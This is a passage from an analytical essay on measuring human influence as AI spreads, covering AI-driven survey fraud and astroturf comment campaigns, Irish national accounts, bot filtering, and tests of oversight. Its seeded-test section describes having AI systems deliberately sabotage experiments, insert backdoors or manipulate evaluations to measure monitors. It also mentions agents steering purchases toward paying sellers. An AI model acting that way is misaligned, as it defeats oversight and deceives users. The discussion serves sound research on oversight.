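The flagged responses changed the results. The average rating of how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys was 2.33 on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, got past every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1, which would deter people who want the payment but not someone who wants to change a poll's result. At that price, 52 responses would cost about $324, though the operator would also have to get 52 accounts into the sample. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, also point out that agents are rapidly getting cheaper and that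 their operators can learn what to avoid from every published test. They suggest watching for answers that become too similar, since copies of one model vary less than people do.

Some contamination is easy to see. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was expected to draw about 60 responses. It received 32 in three weeks, and in the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, most of them apparently AI-generated. If only 28 fake responses had arrived, the survey would have reached its target and perhaps nobody would have checked.

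A real person can also take a survey and let a chatbot write the answers, and the tests may not detect this. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI on open-ended questions. A survey limited to verified humans would still include these answers. Survey fraud also predates AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes suspected bots that turned out to be people abroad with little English who were filling in surveys for money.

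### Fake comments on net neutrality

American federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

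An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments opposing repeal. Another 1.6 million in favour of net neutrality came from a source that investigators couldn't identify. Congress also received half a million fake letters.

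The industry campaign hired marketing firms that collect people's contact details. The firms copied names and addresses they already had and said these people had agreed to join the campaign. One firm used information stolen in a data breach. According to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*, another used a text-generation program to produce over a million comments, five years before ChatGPT. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

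About 8.5 million fake comments supported repeal and about 9.3 million opposed it, so the total probably didn't decide anything. An agency has to consider the arguments in the comments, but it doesn't have to follow the majority. A count can still help an official justify a decision they have already made. The organisers wanted the numbers partly for this reason, and they wrote in internal documents of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

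Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI can now produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. Investigators looking for repeated text would find much less of it. They could still ask the people named on the comments whether they had written them, which officials in California tried next.

### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

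In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that they would save about 2,500 lives.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, though most items on its agenda attract a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a consultant who is also a partner at a large lobbying firm, had hired CiviClick. The firm's clients include the parent company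 of the local gas utility, but Klink did not say who had paid for the campaign.

It is mostly unknown whether the people named in the comments had consented. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that the agency contacted 172 of them and that five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Even taken at face value, these replies reveal little about the other 167. People who had not sent letters might have been especially likely to reply because the enquiry surprised them, or they might have deleted it as spam. The agency calls the check inconclusive. It also found several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one message that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had written.

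AI's role is also disputed. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used its AI tools for this campaign, and says it contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each comment came from a different person, about one in 25 of those people responded. The case is reasonable evidence that a campaign sent some comments without people's knowledge, but poor evidence that a language model wrote them.

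Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote either. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced it, and Klink has claimed that they "made a massive difference", though as a consultant he benefits from saying so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so any of these pressures could have changed the outcome.

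In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate the campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules. The state Senate voted 38–0 for SB 1159, which would exclude AI systems from the meaning of "person" in several public-participation laws. That definition alone would not help someone whose name appears on a letter they never saw, since the supposed author is a real person. Amendments proposed in June would make it unlawful to claim falsely that somebody had taken part, and would protect people's right to use AI for their own comments. The civil-liberties groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers for the public and did little about fraud.

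### Machine-written letters to legislators

Legislators receive letters outside any formal comment process, and their staff have to guess which ones deserve attention. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether machine-written letters would get less attention. In 2020, they wrote advocacy letters on six issues and used them to prompt GPT-3, an early language model, to write hundreds more. They then sent about 35,000 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random who received human-written letters and who received machine-written ones.

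On three issues, legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 and letters written by people at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they replied to the GPT-3 letters less often, by about two percentage points on average. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

The experiment is good evidence that staff mostly did not screen these letters out, though a reply doesn't show that a letter had influence, because an office may send everyone a standard answer. If staff respond by trusting all letters less, real constituents lose influence too. Suppose an office receives 200 letters on a bill and believes that half are fake. If it can't tell which half, it makes sense to count them as 100 letters, so each real writer counts for half as much as before.

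Replying to a message can reveal that it is fake. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and discovered that the supposed senders had never written to them. A county commissioner may have time to send such replies, but an office with tens of thousands of messages would need software to do it, and the answers might come from the supposed senders' software instead of the people themselves.

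### Votes when the state needs its citizens less

In the earlier model, M = h + a and W = k·h, most of the trouble comes from machine activity, a. In a properly run election a is zero, so the number of votes, M, equals the number of people who voted, h. But k, which here is how much a vote affects what the state does, could fall while turnout stays at 65% for decades, and the election results would not show it.

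Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect such a fall. States have needed their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed rulers to make institutions more responsive. A government that wanted a skilled workforce had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had to offer ordinary people some political rights. Collecting taxes also depends on most people paying without being forced.

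Dictators have needed people too. They rely on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. So a ruler cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that soldiers come from.

AI could weaken each of these constraints. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance can do some of the work of soldiers and police, and surveillance may also let a government stop a protest before it grows. In the milder version of the argument, elections continue and politicians still sign laws, but they rely on AI systems to work out what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law means. Competition between states would push even reluctant governments to automate.

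Retired people are hard for this account to explain. They pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Votes evidently have some influence of their own as long as losing an election means losing office. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people hold rights the state grants to everyone, including the workers it needs, and that no state has yet had an electorate it could do without entirely. Both points are plausible, and evidence from present-day democracies can't settle the question because they all still depend on workers.

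### What oil-funded states show

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as existing examples. These states get much of their revenue from selling oil or another resource rather than from taxing their people.

Equatorial Guinea is an extreme example of GDP being a poor guide to living standards. *World Report 2014*, by Human Rights Watch, gives its GDP per head as about $32,000, the highest in Africa, but the country ranked only 136th of 187 on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Its rank would have been even lower without the high income, because the index combines income with schooling and life expectancy. Part of the gap exists simply because GDP includes profits that foreign oil companies take out of the country, and not because the state is unresponsive.

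The case also provides little evidence about whether oil destroys democracy, because Equatorial Guinea and Norway each kept the kind of government they had before oil. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, well over a decade before large-scale oil production began. Norway was an established democracy when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one, at or near the top of the same index.

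Studies of many countries had seemed to support a more general effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But the causation could run the other way. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, so oil makes up most of its exports, and it may be undemocratic for the same underlying reasons.

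To get around this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records that for some countries go back to the nineteenth century. If resources undermine democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more democratic, as it comes to rely on them. They found no such general effect, and some results pointed to a small benefit for democracy.

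Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to receive the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil had been an obstacle to democracy since about 1980. This fits the state-dependence argument better than a simple resource curse would, because that argument is about who pays for the government. The reading is still disputed, the period is fairly short, and many of the big producers are neighbours in the Middle East with much else in common.

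The comparison with oil probably understates how independent of its citizens AI could make a state. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even the richest oil states have needed people to staff their security forces and civil service. A state that automated those as well would be more independent of its citizens than any in Haber and Menaldo's data, because no such state has existed.

In other respects oil looks worse than AI. A government can own an oilfield outright, while the profits from AI may go to private companies, perhaps in another country, which it would have to tax. Those companies might then gain the influence that voters lose. Oil prices also sometimes collapse, and a government short of money may have to tax its citizens again. The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is stronger than any evidence that it brings down established democracies, where much of the AI industry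 is based.

The small Gulf monarchies illustrate relative disempowerment better than Equatorial Guinea does. Citizens of Qatar have high incomes, free healthcare and little say over who governs them. They are a small minority of residents, since foreigners do most of the work. So a government can provide for its citizens without needing much from them, and Qatar's has done so for decades.

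## Separating the human part of existing statistics

The least disruptive way to repair an indicator that mixes people's activity with machines' (M = h + a) is to keep publishing M and report the human part, h, beside it. Laws, budgets and forecasts that depend on M can continue to use it, and readers can see when the two numbers diverge. Ireland has done something similar with its national accounts since 2017. There, foreign companies rather than machines made GDP grow without residents doing the work or receiving the income.

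### How Ireland adjusts its GDP

A foreign company can move a patent to an Irish subsidiary and pay a factory in another country to make the product. If the subsidiary owns the goods, their sale counts as an Irish export and the profit enters Irish GDP, even if hardly anyone in Ireland worked on them. In 2015 a few multinationals moved very valuable assets to Ireland. In July 2016 official statisticians raised their estimate of GDP growth for 2015 from 7.8% to 26.3%, a figure that the economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics". Irish jobs and wages had not grown at anything close to that rate.

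Gross national income (GNI) only partly corrects for this. It subtracts income that goes to foreign owners, but accountants calculate profit after depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value. Suppose a foreign-owned subsidiary in Ireland adds €100 million to GDP. It pays €10 million in wages, writes off €50 million on its patents, pays €5 million in tax and sends the remaining €35 million to its parent company. GNI subtracts only the €35 million, so it still includes €65 million, of which people in Ireland receive €15 million through wages and taxes.

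Modified gross national income, or GNI*, removes the other €50 million. A review group recommended the measure after the 2015 episode. It excludes depreciation on imported research and intellectual property, depreciation on aircraft that leasing companies own through Ireland but airlines fly elsewhere, and the income of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but run the business mostly from abroad. The 2025 amounts come from *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

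| Step from GDP to GNI* in 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net income going abroad, mostly multinationals' profits | −172.4 |
| GNI | 430.0 |
| Depreciation on imported research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of companies with relocated headquarters | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| GNI* | 334.0 |

Ireland's GNI* was 55.4% of GDP, down from about 60% in 2017. According to the CSO's *Key Findings* (2026), GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025, GNI* by 4.7% and personal spending by 2.6%. Sectors dominated by multinationals grew by 14.5%, and domestic sectors by 2.2%. GDP grew about three times as fast as personal spending, so someone who looked only at GDP would have overestimated how good the year was for households, judging by their spending.

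The adjusted figures are also steadier than GDP. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland's GDP rises by 12% despite year of economic shocks* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 12.3% for GDP growth in 2025. The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026) gives two estimates for the first quarter of 2026, −12.1% and, a month later, −7.0%. The estimate for the next quarter went from 3.9% to 10.2%. But GNI* is annual, and the 2025 figure came out in July 2026, so if households had begun to fall behind in January 2025, GNI* would have shown it a year and a half later.

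GNI* also separates residents from foreigners, which is not the same as separating people from machines. If an Irish family owned a factory with no workers, all its profit would stay in GNI*.

GNI* also includes corporation tax. This makes sense for a measure of welfare, since the government can spend the money on residents, but it makes the country's measured income depend on a handful of firms. Fitzgerald and O'Shea (2026), in *The Irish economy in the 2020s*, find that national income after depreciation grew by 4.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, and by 3.6% without windfall corporation tax, meaning receipts that domestic activity can't explain. Corporation tax now supplies nearly a quarter of Irish government revenue. This is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, a state funded by something other than its citizens' work, and GNI* records it as higher national income.

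### AI investment in the Irish figures

Irish officials use modified domestic demand (MDD) for a more timely picture than GNI* gives. MDD is a quarterly total of personal, government and investment spending, excluding investment in leased aircraft and in intellectual property that companies trade across borders. But MDD includes servers, and unlike GDP it doesn't subtract imports, so foreign equipment for an Irish data centre raises it by the equipment's full price.

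In June 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland reported that imports of AI-related capital goods had reached about €8.1 billion in 2025, more than half of modified investment in machinery and equipment. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those goods probably left the country again as part of exports. Even so, the bank expected AI hardware to make three series more volatile and harder to interpret: modified investment, modified domestic demand (MDD) and the modified current account, which tracks trade and income flows with other countries. In the first quarter of 2026 MDD was 4.3% higher than a year earlier, while output in domestic sectors was up 1.4% and the labour force survey showed no growth in jobs.

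MDD has misled in both directions. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose by 2.3% while personal spending rose by only 0.1%, according to first estimates in the CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 3 2025*. In the second quarter of 2026, it fell by 0.8% because investment dropped, while personal spending rose by 1.0% and employees' pay by 1.3%, according to the CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 2 2026* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'* (2026) reports a warning from Ireland's Department of Finance that even bespoke measures like MDD should be interpreted "with caution as indicators of domestic activity" if one industry with few links to the labour market drives them. By September, The Irish Times' *Noisy headline data underlines uselessness of traditional measures for Irish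 economy* (2026) said the AI boom had made the year's growth look better.

The large swings in GDP itself came from pharmaceutical exports rather than AI, especially exports of an ingredient in weight-loss drugs (FitzGerald, 2026).

GNI* isn't on the Central Bank's list, and it should be fairly safe for now because buying an imported server creates no income in Ireland. It could be distorted later, when foreign-owned data centres earn money. The owners' profit leaves GNI*, but the depreciation on their servers stays in. GNI* was meant to remove this kind of distortion, but its adjustment covers only intellectual property and aircraft. Depreciation on AI hardware builds up fast because the hardware loses half its value in about 1.9 years, compared with nine years for Irish imports in general. If €8.1 billion of it went into foreign-owned Irish data centres every year, yearly depreciation would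 eventually approach €8.1 billion, or 2.4% of today's GNI*. This is an upper bound because some of the hardware is re-exported.

Fitzgerald and O'Shea prefer net national income, which subtracts all depreciation and so would not have this gap. It grew by 6.2% in 2025, so it does not necessarily show a weaker economy. To split it between foreign and domestic firms, they had to combine published accounts with tax records and make some guesses, such as assigning half the windfall tax to manufacturing and half to information technology. They suggest that the statistics office calculate the split itself, because it holds company data that it cannot publish.

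The Irish method works well when the distorting items are few, large and already visible in company accounts. Its list of exclusions must be updated, though, because a list written for patents and aircraft doesn't cover other kinds of assets that companies buy later.

### Who receives the income

To tell whether people gain from automated production at home, statisticians have to look at how income is distributed. The simplest measure is the median, the income of the household in the middle. If five households earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, both the mean and the median are 40. If the richest buys a stake in an AI company and its income rises to 260, the mean doubles to 80 and the median stays at 40. But the median would also stay at 40 if the poorest household lost all its income.

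Distributional national accounts divide all of national income among the population, so that growth can be reported for each income group, which GDP per head does not show. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman published such accounts for the United States in 2018. They found that average pre-tax income per adult rose by about 60% between 1980 and 2014, while the average for the poorer half of adults stayed at about $16,000 a year.

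The data come mainly from tax returns and household surveys, which tax authorities and statistical offices hold under strict confidentiality. The data miss income that people hide. They also don't show profits that a company retains as income on any shareholder's tax return, so researchers have to assign those profits by assumption. Gerald Auten and David Splinter use much the same American tax data with different assumptions and find a far smaller rise in the top 1%'s share. The dispute would matter more in an economy where AI companies earned much of the income and kept it to buy more computers.

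Even perfect distributional accounts would describe people's welfare and not their influence over production.

### What people would accept to give up a good

People also benefit from things they don't pay for, which income statistics miss. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues propose a supplement called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), based on how much money people would accept to give up a good. Researchers offer each participant a choice, such as keeping Facebook or going without it for a month in return for $20, and vary the payment from person to person. They carry out some of the choices so that participants have a reason to answer honestly. From the share who refuse each payment, they estimate how much the good is worth to its users. In one of the group's surveys, the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

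Satellite accounts for AI would count how much machines supply, while GDP-B estimates what that supply is worth to people. GDP-B is one way to measure b, the value of a unit of machine activity in the earlier model. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, nearly all of it outside GDP.

The method needs thousands of participants, money to pay some of them, and a way to check that they stop using the product, which may require the company's help. Its worst weakness is that it counts dependence as a benefit. Someone who has forgotten how to write a letter without a chatbot will demand more money to give up the chatbot than someone who just finds it handy, so GDP-B would rise as people's skills declined.

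People may also value a product only because everybody else uses it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month if others stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. Researchers who asked only the usual question, about leaving alone, would have recorded a large benefit from something the students on average preferred to be without. Researchers can ask about collective as well as individual withdrawal, and probably should for AI tools that workers adopt mainly to keep up with colleagues.

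### Counting human visitors

Website owners can estimate human traffic by filtering out bots, as Wikimedia did when it revised its page views. But filters remove some people and miss some bots, and these errors don't cancel out as the mix of traffic changes. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 bots visit a site, and the filter wrongly removes 5% of the people and misses 10% of the bots. The filtered count is 950 + 100 = 1,050, close to the true 1,000. If bots triple to 3,000, the count rises to 950 + 300 = 1,250. Human traffic appears to have grown by 19%, although the number of people hasn't changed.

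An owner who knows the error rates can correct for this. If T is total visits, C is the number the filter counts as human, p is the share of people it removes and m is the share of bots it misses, then

h = (C − m·T) / (1 − p − m).

With C = 1,250 and T = 4,000, this gives (1,250 − 400)/0.85 = 1,000, the right answer. But p and m are hard to know. The owner has to test the filter on visits whose origin is known, and bot operators who learn how it works will raise m without notice. Publishing the estimate with a range, alongside the total, would at least show how much the estimate depends on the filter.

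AI agents that identify themselves are easier to separate from human visitors. Under a scheme that several web companies have begun to use, an AI company publishes a cryptographic key and its agent signs each request, so a site can verify which company's agent is visiting. The signature doesn't show whether a person asked for the visit. Scrapers built to pass as human won't sign their requests, so a count of signed requests gives only a minimum for machine traffic.

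A proof-of-personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which credential they hold. The issuer checks once that the person is real and doesn't already have a credential, for example by inspecting a passport or, as the company World does, scanning their irises. In the design that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out in 2024, the holder shows each site a different pseudonym, so sites can't combine their records to track them across the web.

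Holders can still sell a credential or lend it to an agent, and a site would then count a person who never visited. Other people will have no suitable documents or will refuse to enrol. If 30% of readers refused, a count of credentialed visitors would be 30% too low even if no reader had left. The privacy risk depends heavily on the issuer. A person can replace a stolen password but not an iris. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting iris data there.

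Personhood checks are too intrusive for counting page views. Many people read about an illness or a political movement precisely because nobody asks who they are. A website could instead pay a random sample of people to share their browsing records and estimate human readership from those, much as television companies have long measured audiences. Personhood checks make more sense for surveys and public consultations, where one operator posing as many people can change the result and participants expect to give some information about themselves.

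### Purchases by AI agents

Household spending has so far been decent evidence of what people want, because somebody had to choose each item. If an AI agent does the shopping, the household still pays and GDP still counts the purchase as consumption. The total can be correct but weaker evidence of what people want.

Payment systems are starting to record what buyers authorise. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has buyers sign digital "mandates". A buyer who is present signs for a specific basket and price. Otherwise, the buyer signs instructions in advance, such as a limit of €150 for running shoes in a given size, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. A statistical office could use these records to divide household spending into purchases people chose themselves, baskets they approved, and purchases an agent made under general instructions. For a household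 that spends €500 a month, the split might be €200, €200 and €100. If the last category's share grew steadily, the office would see choice passing to software well before total spending changed.

Banks, shops and AI companies each hold only part of these records. No government should have all of them, because what people buy can reveal their illnesses, religion and love affairs. Companies could instead report totals for each category, though they would need a common definition of approval.

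A mandate shows that a buyer permitted a purchase, but not that they wanted it. Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission requests, and shoppers may well approve nearly every basket too. An instruction to keep the kitchen stocked permits almost any food purchase. An agent could also favour sellers that pay its developer while staying within every limit the buyer set. Returns and complaints would reveal some of these problems, but only those the buyer noticed. Spending can therefore be traced fairly well to a person's authority, but only partly to their preferences.

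Purchases between companies' agents are a smaller problem for GDP, which leaves out most goods and services that firms use up in making other products. But these purchases would inflate cruder indicators, such as the number of card payments or online orders.

### Work that people and machines do together

All of these methods assume that the human part exists as a separate quantity, but often it doesn't. Suppose a translator working alone produces 40 pages of acceptable text in a week, a machine working alone produces 50, and together they produce 100. Adding the translator raises the machine's output by 50 pages, and adding the machine raises the translator's by 60. These contributions sum to 110 pages, more than the pair produced.

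The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide the total, gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The translator adds 40 pages if she comes first and 50 if she comes second, so her share is 45 and the machine's is 55. The shares always sum to the total and satisfy some reasonable fairness conditions. But they depend on what each party could do alone, which somebody would have to measure again with every new model. If next year's machine can produce 80 pages alone and the pair still produces 100, the translator's share falls to 30, though she does the same work. The share may fairly reflect her bargaining power, but it is an odd measure of her effort.

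The objection is strongest when neither party can produce anything without the other. By one way of counting, each is then responsible for the whole output, and an equal split is just a convention. A statistic such as "58% of this software is human" would be falsely precise.

The difficulty of dividing output between people and machines matters less for quantities that attach to people rather than products. Wages, hours worked and the number of people employed can still be counted however closely the two work together. The Irish accounts succeeded in a similar way, because statisticians removed particular payments and write-offs instead of trying to calculate what share of a drug or a phone was Irish. For output itself, an honest report would have three categories (people alone, machines alone, and both together) and leave the third undivided. If almost everything fell into the third category,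 the method would reveal little about the human part, and software may already be close to that point.

### The United Nations' work beyond GDP

The United Nations is trying to get countries to agree on indicators to use alongside GDP. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states asked for a group of independent experts to recommend a limited number of these indicators that every country could use. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the group in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as its chairs. Under the Pact's timetable, the group was due to report during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026, and governments would then discuss its recommendations. Any list they agree on would be a recommendation, so countries could keep judging themselves by GDP.

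The Pact frames the task as measuring sustainable development, so automation is not its main concern. Health, schooling and inequality are obvious candidates for a list of indicators, and all three could improve in a country whose citizens were losing influence. A short list is easier to publicise than a long one, but it leaves less room for contested indicators such as citizens' influence.

A more technical reform may do more to separate the machine part. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the rulebook for calculating GDP. It gives more prominence to measures that subtract depreciation, as Fitzgerald and O'Shea recommend for Ireland, and calls for countries to show AI separately within software investment. It also treats data as an asset, so a company's spending on building a database will count as investment and raise GDP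 whether or not anyone's income changes. Most countries will probably need until about 2030 to apply the new rules.

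## Testing whether people still influence outcomes

Counting people's work, income or visits separately from those of machines shows how much people take part, but not whether they influence outcomes. People have influence only to the extent that outcomes would change if they wanted something else. Some researchers have therefore proposed indicators of who makes decisions, and others want to test directly whether a person's choice changes the outcome.

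### Indicators of who decides

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. In the economy, they would track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. In culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content is made mainly by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law.

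The results depend heavily on how a statistician defines these quantities. Suppose a company's AI places 990 orders of $1,000 each in a year, while its directors approve ten investments of $2 million each. The AI makes 99% of the decisions but controls less than 5% of the money. The qualifiers "major" and "widely consumed" therefore matter. On Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads but very few plays, so counting uploads would greatly exaggerate AI's share of what people listen to.

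Legislative complexity is probably the weakest of these indicators. Tax codes were too complex for most citizens to follow long before AI, and legislators could use AI either to write laws that nobody reads or to put existing ones into plain language. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also want to track how changes in one area affect another, for example through AI's role in lobbying, because a shift that looks tolerable in the economy may weaken the political system that is supposed to correct it.

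### Why adoption is not disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed indicators don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost influence in any important sense, and many would be pleased to have AI do so much valuable work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem by including how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement among their open research questions.

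*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people who delegate a decision may still have effective rights over it, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Imagine two hospitals that use AI to schedule operations. At one, managers can change the priorities and see a different schedule the next day, and a second supplier could take over within a month. At the other, only the supplier can change the priorities, and nobody on the staff remembers how to draw up a schedule. AI makes 100% of the scheduling decisions at both, but an inspector could tell them apart by asking each to change a priority or run the schedule by hand for a day.

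The forum post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, and treating people's own reports of disempowerment as a sign of it. Asking people is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

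Complaints may be more informative than reassurance, since employees gain little by admitting confusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". It also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code now. Two quotations can't show how common this is, but an approval rate wouldn't reveal either person's experience.

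### Seeded tests

A seeded test places known errors among real items and measures how many a reviewer catches. Airports have used such tests on X-ray screeners for decades. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could be bad at spotting them for an entire career without anyone noticing. Software therefore adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the screener sees a message that the threat was fake. If the screener lets it through, the software records a miss.

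Planting known errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses, which an approval rate does not measure. Suppose a company plants 40 false invoices among the real ones over several months, and its reviewer catches 12. The catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. If the reviewer also rejected 60 of 10,000 real invoices, all correctly, a 30% catch rate implies that the real invoices contained about 200 errors and that the reviewer missed about 140. Across the whole interval, the number missed ranges from about 70 to 270. With 400 planted invoices and 120 caught, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to between 26% and 35%.

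Even the smaller test rules out the possibility that the reviewer catches most errors. But the calculation assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and an AI system may make others.

Planting errors also changes how people review. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A company that plants many errors may therefore measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers would achieve in an ordinary week. Airports benefit from this effect, because regularly showing screeners fake threat images may keep them alert for real threats.

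*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI to do AI research. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of the company's research environment, then count how many attempts its oversight catches. Using a copy prevents real harm but makes the test less realistic, and a system that misbehaves on command may not act like one that does so unprompted. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal mainly tests automated monitors. A company could get an excellent score even if none of its researchers understood the work.

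Even when reviewers catch many errors, the institution may still respond slowly or fear legal liability, two failures that a commenter on the forum post raised. A company can detect slow responses by tracking what happens to the planted errors after the reviewer catches them. Of the 12 invoices the reviewer caught, managers might stop payment on six within a week, take a month over three and never deal with the other three. The organisation would then have stopped 6 of 40 errors in time, or 15%, half the reviewer's own rate. Somebody outside the department would have to withdraw the false invoices before anyone paid them.

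Liability is harder to deal with, because a poor result creates a written record that the organisation knew its review was weak. The organisations with the weakest review may therefore be the least willing to run the test.

### Whether people can predict or explain a system

People have less influence over a system if they can't tell what it will do. The forum post compares artists who can realise a particular vision with people who prompt an AI to generate art and choose among the results, which is closer to curating. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, call how well a person can predict a model's behaviour its "simulatability".

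A test of whether people can predict an AI system's decisions needs a baseline. If the system approves 90% of loan applications, a loan officer who correctly forecasts 45 of 50 decisions has done no better than someone who forecasts approval every time. Prediction also doesn't prove control, since a commuter can know when the last train leaves and have no power to delay it. A more revealing test would let the loan officer change a rule, such as the minimum income, and forecast which decisions would change. Someone who could do that reliably would understand the system and have some control over it.

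Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are oral examinations of the people responsible for a piece of AI research. An independent auditor selects the work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions them for perhaps ninety minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. For each important aspect of the design, the software and the process, at least one person must give an adequate explanation. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding.

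If a fraction q of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits a quarter would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits to be as likely to find one. Seventeen audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time at that lower rate, so the company can't tell from a single failure how widespread the problem is.

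### Influence in bits

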